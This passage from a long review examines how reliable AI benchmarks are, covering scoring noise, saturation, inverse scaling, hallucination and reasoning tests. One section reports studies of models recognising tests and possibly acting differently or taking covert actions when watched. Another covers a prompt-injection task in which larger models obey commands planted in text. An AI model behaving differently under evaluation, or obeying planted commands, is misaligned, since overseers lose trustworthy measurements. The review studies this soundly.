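| 24 | 16 | 4 points | 3.2 points |

The lead is probably real in the first case and still uncertain in the second. Readers cannot tell which case applies if the scores are published without question-level results.

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Miller recommends having it answer each question several times and averaging the results. If the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score. These methods address only random error, so a contaminated or badly designed test can still have a very small standard error.

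### Graders that make mistakes

Exact matching is still the most common way to score answers, but 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use a language model to grade at least some answers. Model grading makes it practical to test long, open-ended answers, but the grader adds its own errors. Li and colleagues had six models judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. All the conversations were real, but which model had written them explained 11% of the variation in the verdicts. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most realistic. Judges hardly favoured their own model family, so using a grader from a different company would not have fixed the problem. Testers can instead check the grader's verdicts against human ones, separately for each model under test.

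Ordinary scoring software can fail too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran MATH's own reference solutions through a widely used evaluation program, and the solutions scored only about 70%. They worked with the program's developers to correct the error in 2025.

### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this on 60 benchmarks with the index

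S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the noise. To stop a few huge tests from dominating the results, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model gets 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth gets 92%. Their method gives a high index of 0.86, but the usual standard error gives a low one of 0.05. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore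 better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test questions private did not prevent saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. They gave ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, as an example of an expert-made benchmark that had lasted. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% on the third version of ARC-AGI and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Scores this high show that the model can do the tasks, but they don't show how much harder a task it could do.

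### Models that change or disappear

Outsiders cannot repeat a test once the developer has changed or withdrawn the model, as happened with the early versions of GPT-3.5 and with Claude Fable 5. Even testers with access may be measuring more than one model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Artificial Analysis, a testing company, found that Fable 5 sent about 8% of its tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and published a score that combined both models' answers. Vals AI, another tester, published one score that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Both approaches are reasonable, but including the older model's answers measures the product as a whole, while counting refusals as failures measures what Fable 5 itself will do.

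Scores are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. It also advises against comparing its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because the questions and graders have changed.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each company did best. The models were asked to make this judgment, so the results don't show how often they would make it unprompted.

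System cards report how often models mention in their chains of thought that they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra did this in roughly 40% to 50% of samples in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, but in about 10% of simulated coding work at OpenAI. The rate depends on the test, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its experiments. These figures are lower bounds on how often models recognise a test, since they may do so without mentioning it, as Anthropic reports Claude Mythos 5 does.

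Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments that added or removed remarks about being tested in the chain of thought. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that this changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Recognition could bias results in either direction, because a model may behave better if it thinks someone is watching, or worse if it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

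This mostly affects tests of behaviour, where testers want to know what a model would do in real use. Apollo measured low rates of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Common and rare safeguards

In Bean and colleagues' review, most benchmarks came with a definition of what they tested, and 53% came with some evidence of validity. Fewer included a comparison to similar tests (35%) or a human baseline (32%), and only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Developers have searched training text for test questions since at least GPT-3, but they rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the result. OpenAI and Anthropic now regularly report signs that their models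 recognise tests, which few benchmark papers did before 2025.

Some of the rarely used safeguards need very little computing power. Xiao and Cheng did their whole analysis on a laptop, without running any models, because earlier researchers had published each model's result on every question.

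## Errors that persist or grow with scale

Benchmark scores usually rise with scale, but on some tests that people find easy, larger models do worse than smaller ones. Researchers call this inverse scaling. Many early examples have disappeared because models grew further or developers trained or prompted them differently. Other errors, such as invented facts, are still common in 2026 models.

### Repeating popular misconceptions

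Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) argued in *TruthfulQA* that better predictors should therefore repeat popular misconceptions more often. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, while a person answered 94% truthfully. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

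TruthfulQA's scoring favors small models somewhat, because an uninformative answer counts as truthful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not evade the question. The choice of questions could also have biased the result, because 437 of them were left after Lin and colleagues discarded those that the largest GPT-3 model reliably got right. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. The GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used to select the questions, showed the same decline as GPT-3. The most likely explanation is that the models learned the misconceptions from their training text.

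### A contest to find more examples

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest that offered prizes of up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples along with results from GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. Eleven of the 99 entries won, and crowd workers agreed with at least 98% of the answers in those tasks. Each winner received a third prize of $5,000. None won a larger prize, largely because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

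The organisers proposed four causes, based on examining the tasks rather than on experiments:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | The prompt redefines π as 462, and the model still gives its first digit as 3 |
| Imitation of human mistakes | Modus Tollens | Told that John has a dog if he has a pet, and that he has no dog, the model denies that he has no pet |
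| An easier task replaces the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | The model rounds to two decimal places instead of two significant figures |
| Correct but misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | The model judges a bet by its result |

In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt describes ten bets and states whether each was a good decision. In these examples, the good bets all won and the bad bets all lost. The model must then judge a new bet. In one example of this final question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The expected value is 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −$46.70, so the bet was a bad decision, but David wins. A model that has learned to answer "yes" whenever a bet wins will get this question wrong. Small models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and accuracy fell below that at around 10²² operations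 of training compute.

### Curves that turn back up

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance kept getting worse on four tasks, improved throughout on one, and fell and then rose on the other six.

| PaLM accuracy by number of parameters | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
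|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task" that leads to the wrong answer. Suppose a model does the real task on a share t of two-option questions, does the distractor task on a share d, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

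t + (1 − t − d)/2 = 1/2 + (t − d)/2

A small model can do neither task, so it guesses and scores 50%. If a medium-sized model does the distractor task on 60% of questions and never does the real one, it scores 20%. Accuracy recovers once the share of questions on which models do the real task starts to grow faster than the share on which they do the distractor task. This explanation fits Hindsight Neglect well, but the researchers call it speculative and did not test it.

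Some of the recoveries were weak. The largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on Resisting Correction, where a model must copy a sentence exactly, including its mistake. GPT-4 scored below chance on Memo Trap, where a model must give a famous phrase a new ending.

Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In the Prompt Injection task, the model must copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Loss on the correct output fell until about 10²¹ operations and then rose, because models that had become better at following instructions also followed the commands in the sentences. Extrapolating from the early part of the curve would have been too optimistic for this task and too pessimistic for Hindsight Neglect. A steady trend over several model sizes is therefore weak evidence about the next size, unless researchers know which competing skills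 produce it.

### When longer answers are worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks where a longer chain of thought lowers a model's accuracy. In one, a model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%.

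The DeepSeek comparison ranked five answers to each question by length, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain why longer answers were less accurate. But a model may write more when it is already making an error, in which case length would be a symptom of the error. R1's accuracy did not decline in this way when Gema and colleagues set its reasoning budget. The Claude result is stronger evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy, because Claude's accuracy fell under both procedures.

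In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned longer. Including a few real students and their grades in the prompt largely corrected this. Longer reasoning also lowered accuracy on some logic puzzles, but not on four ordinary sets of arithmetic problems.

Larger models may also lose accuracy by over-elaborating without being asked to reason at length. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Hakim then asked three small and four large models to answer these 115 problems briefly, for example in under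 50 words for mathematics.

| | Ordinary prompt | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Large models | 40.2% | 66.5% |
| Small models' lead | 44.2 points | 14.8 points |

The experiment shows that many of the large models' failures depended on the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that length caused them. Hakim chose the problems because large models did badly on them, so almost any change of prompt would probably have raised their scores somewhat. The experiment did not include a reworded prompt with no length limit, which would have shown how much. Hakim also picked large models that were especially prone to the problem, and describes the reduction in the gap as an upper bound. On two benchmarks the large models moved ahead, but these results rest on only 13 and 11 problems. On BoolQ, a reading test, shorter answers did not help.

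### Facts learned in one direction

Some failures stay about the same as models get larger. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people, such as "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. When a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, the 175-billion-parameter model was right 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, accuracy was 0.1%. For facts learned with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained order and 0% in reverse. When the model had to supply the name for these name-first facts, the correct name was no more probable than a random one at any size of GPT-3.

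Models can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores it. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does not directly make A more probable after B.

Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text. Berglund and colleagues also used only parents that GPT-4 had already named correctly, which favours the first direction.

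Changing the training objective reduces the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method improved Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their normal order. With the same compute, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the usual way. The researchers argue that more text alone won't remove the curse, because many facts are so rare that they appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

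### Why models invent facts

Rare facts also help to explain hallucination, in which a model states a plausible falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that base models must make some such errors even if their training text contains none. Its main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them.

Let s be the share of training examples that give a birthday mentioned only once. By a result that goes back to Alan Turing, s is also an estimate of how often the next birthday will belong to someone the text has not yet covered. The model has no information about these people, and for each of them 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. With N training examples, the error rate is almost certainly at least

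s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. If s is 20%, N is a billion and δ is zero, the model will be wrong at least 19% of the time. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a larger network trained on the same text faces the same limit.

A model can escape the limit by making δ large, for instance by always replying "I don't know". Pretraining discourages this, because a large δ means a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. Post-training has no such constraint, so Kalai and colleagues need a second argument to explain why assistants still hallucinate. They blame the way benchmarks are graded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty.

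"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should decline. At 95% the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. Ordinary grading rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than declining, but the mathematics doesn't show how much of the hallucination in real assistants comes from this. To measure that, developers would have to train otherwise identical models under both kinds of grading.

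Scores on a test that penalises wrong answers have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions, the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones and so scored just above zero. On the company's current leaderboard, *All evaluations*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, but scores only 46. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answers about 22% wrongly and gives no clear answer to the other 10%. So when it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. On an earlier 2026 version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Declining to answer is therefore a separate skill from recalling facts and does not require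 a large model.

Other tests show less progress. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. Five models tested in 2026 invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names, while the best 2024 model invented 3.6%. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six mostly small open models explained non-existent things 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant, but wrongly accepted that they existed only 16.2% of the time when asked about that directly. Models that declined more of these questions also tended to decline more questions about real things, so a model with a low hallucination rate can be less useful.

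### What removed each error

| Error | What has reduced it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Following misleading examples | Scale | Little, on the contest tasks |
| Repeating misconceptions | Post-training | Some, depending on the model |
| Failing to reverse a fact | Training in both directions | Rare facts in models trained the usual way |
| Over-long reasoning | Solved examples or length limits, on some tasks | No general remedy |
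| Inventing rare facts | Training that rewards declining | Still common in 2026 |

The evidence that scale matters is strongest when the models compared were trained the same way, as the PaLM models were. Gema and colleagues also gave nine of the contest tasks to three reasoning models from 2025. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. These models differ from the older ones in both scale and training, so we cannot tell from their scores alone which difference mattered. Written reasoning probably mattered for Modus Tollens, since the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 0% with an ordinary solved example in the prompt and 99.4% when the example included a chain of thought.

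Post-training can also make an error worse. McKenzie and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback declined more steeply on Resisting Correction, although their developers had trained them to follow instructions. Sycophancy also grew with model size in early tests, and post-training can encourage it. The contest organisers expected planted commands to remain a problem at larger scales, because a language model receives instructions and other text as one stream of tokens. They suggested marking the different parts of the input during training.

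## Reasoning tested with altered problems and puzzles

A model that solves a problem by reasoning should still solve it after a change that doesn't affect the method. Researchers test this by changing the names or numbers in a problem, adding an irrelevant remark, or making a puzzle longer under the same rules. Between 2023 and 2025, several such studies found large drops in accuracy, and some concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Later models do much better on many of these tests, and in 2026 AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

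### When the right answer is unlikely text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected this to affect even tasks where likelihood should not matter, and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Each message has only one correct decoding, even if the decoded sentence is an unlikely one.

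| GPT-4's accuracy | Likely answer or common task | Unlikely answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher, by likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words, by likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, by how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

The wrong answers were often fluent. In one decoding task, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

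Bayes' rule shows how such errors can arise:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

For a cipher, the first factor on the right is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, so the second should make no difference. A model that computes the first factor imprecisely will rely on the second and tend towards a more ordinary sentence.

Training for reasoning weakened the effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 decoded 92% of the ciphers with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. It did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, though it used far more tokens than it did with first letters. On a harder sorting task, however, it did better in alphabetical order than in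 reverse.

List reversal still causes errors in 2025 models. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 all became less accurate as the lists got longer. The study did not vary how likely the answers were, so it doesn't show whether the effect of answer likelihood has shrunk further.

### Multiplication and accumulated errors

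Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, plus carrying and adding. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT got 55% of these problems right and GPT-4 got 59%. To see whether training could fix this, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Adding worked steps to the training examples did not help with larger problems, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

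Dziri and colleagues proposed that models recognise pieces of calculations they have seen before and fit them together. Some partly correct answers support this. Even when the full answer was wrong, the models often got the digits that depend on only a small part of the problem right, such as the last digit of 7 × 49, which depends only on the 7 and the 9. Dziri and colleagues also argued that early mistakes compound, so accuracy must fall quickly as the number of steps grows.

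Raju and Netrapalli tested multiplication and another of the same tasks, a dynamic programming problem, on their three newer models. These also fail on long enough inputs, but the researchers blame small errors in attention instead of an inability to combine steps. In their account, the errors build up over the c tokens that the task requires, and the model writes a wrong token when the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two fitted numbers, an error rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can go wrong. If q is 2, it reduces to

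accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.001, accuracy is almost 100% at c = 10, 92% at c = 20, 46% at c = 40 and 14% at c = 80. Accuracy falls steeply after c = 20 even though the model uses the same method throughout.

The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula worked. But a flexible curve can fit many gradual declines, so the fit alone is modest evidence for the proposed cause. Raju and Netrapalli got better evidence by changing the prompt. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 347 became 3x² + 4x + 7 and each digit's place was labeled. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt, as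 expected if the model had been losing track of which digits to use.

### School problems with new numbers and irrelevant remarks

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made some problems longer by adding conditions. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a further price cut after 25 minutes lowers the answer to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. In other problems, they added a remark that doesn't affect the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

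| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (assistant version) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training text and cannot reason logically. Their weakest evidence is the drop in scores when problems are given new names and numbers, which may partly reflect contamination and is close to zero for GPT-4o. Their significance test also treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that those problems are themselves a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their differences are not statistically significant if the problems are treated as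 a sample.

The extra conditions had a large effect on weaker models but almost none on o1-preview, so they don't reveal a limit common to all language models. The irrelevant remarks lowered every model's score, and worked examples with similar remarks did not help the two models tested with them. However, some remarks make the question ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might also assume the donation mattered, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

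Two studies from 2026 help to separate the effect of the amount of irrelevant material from the effect of its resemblance to the question. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open-weight models a four-step deduction and added rules that the deduction did not need. Adding 32 rules did not affect most models. With 128, some still got everything right while others fell to 80%. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with only 64. Neither larger models nor those trained for reasoning were reliably more resistant. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractors did more harm the more they resembled the question. Models also wrote longer chains of thought when the resemblance was closer, apparently because they mistook the distractors for useful information. Gema and colleagues had similarly found longer reasoning and lower accuracy with their fruit-counting problem.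 Some newer models therefore still have the weakness that the kiwi problem exposed, but these studies used different problems and can't show how much it has shrunk.

### The dispute over puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

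The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 with the ordinary V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached the size where the reasoning models failed, these models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

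Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the tests.

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with three seats in the boat, yet the study had counted these cases as failures. This objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them.
- Long answers may not fit. At about ten tokens a move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens.
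- Models may stop early because they judge the answer too long. Some wrote that they were doing so. This can't explain most of the failures at eight disks, because the first illegal move typically came around the 40th of 255.
- Several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training text, and that they wanted to know whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

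Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position each time. It still struggled from about eight disks, so the length of the answer did not fully explain the difficulty. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

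On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. This version is easy despite its length, because one pair can ferry the others across and no actor leaves their agent. The hard cases were four or five pairs with three seats. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and two seats, where the models tested by Shojaee and colleagues had mostly failed. The researchers had cited that early failure in defence of their conclusion, but it seems to have been a weakness of particular models.

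Raju and Netrapalli removed the need to find a solution by giving the model a rule that uses the move's number in binary to pick the disk. Move 12, for example, is 1100, whose last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the model should move the third-smallest disk. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, and followed their formula. They conclude that the failures are accumulated slips, since the task no longer required any reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues had interpreted a similar result as a failure of reasoning, because they count following a procedure reliably as part of reasoning.

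More recent models fail on large puzzles too. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often dropped by more than 50% past some level of difficulty. Utsho and colleagues interpret a sudden drop as a sign that models rely on rules of thumb, assuming that real step-by-step reasoning would get worse gradually. But a model that makes each move correctly with probability 0.999 would solve 77% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. The drop is sharp because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. The study also counted any deviation from the required format as a failure, so its results combine mistakes in reasoning with mistakes in presentation.

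The original study still supports a narrower claim that, without tools, reasoning models fail on long sequences of exact steps well before they reach their token limit, even when they have the method. The evidence does not show that they cannot reason, or that longer puzzles are always harder for them.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning or selects it

Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. Either this training gives a model new abilities, or it makes the model use existing ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out by letting base models and RL-trained versions attempt each problem many times. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then for one problem

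pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has one easy and one hard problem. The base model solves the easy one in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

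Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in several model families, with several RL methods, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt but worse with many. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could instead add new kinds of reasoning.

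Scores at large k need careful interpretation because a model given many attempts can get an answer right by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Lucky guesses are much less likely in programming, where a program has to pass tests.

Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) replied that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model did better at many values of k and solved some problems that the starting model failed in every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so this was not a test of RL on a plain base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that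 RL can take a model beyond its base, if developers control the order of the problems. The order might matter because RL can only reinforce successes, so a model learns little from problems it never solves, and training on easier ones first may bring the harder ones within reach.

Shojaee and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the advantage of reasoning models over ordinary ones depends on the task. With equal numbers of tokens, the two kinds of model had similar pass@k on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models did better on AIME and on medium-sized puzzles. But the ordinary models had their own post-training, so these results do not isolate the effect of RL.

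The two positions are closer than they look. Suppose a solution has 20 critical steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so a test with 1,000 attempts will almost certainly find no correct solution. If RL raises the chance at each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 36% of attempts. RL would then have produced a solution that the base model almost never reaches, just by selecting steps that the base model already took half the time.

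### Machine-checked proofs

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

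It was one of several such results that autumn. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the disproof passed Lean's checks too.

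These proofs settle part of the older dispute. Mirzadeh and colleagues defined reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, which excludes memorised solutions. They suggested that models merely copy reasoning from their training text. But nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to memorise, and Lean accepts only valid steps. Their suggestion therefore cannot be right about current systems, unless "copying" includes combining known methods into a new proof, which mathematicians also do. The proofs also rule out a low fixed limit on the number of steps in a model's correct arguments.

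The proofs are much weaker evidence of reliability, because a finished proof doesn't include the failed attempts. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others. If it writes a 10,000-step argument in one go, it has about a 0.005% chance of making no errors. If a checker rejects each wrong step immediately and the model tries again, it will finish after about 10,010 attempted steps on average. The same model could therefore prove a theorem with Lean checking its steps, yet fail a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a checker.

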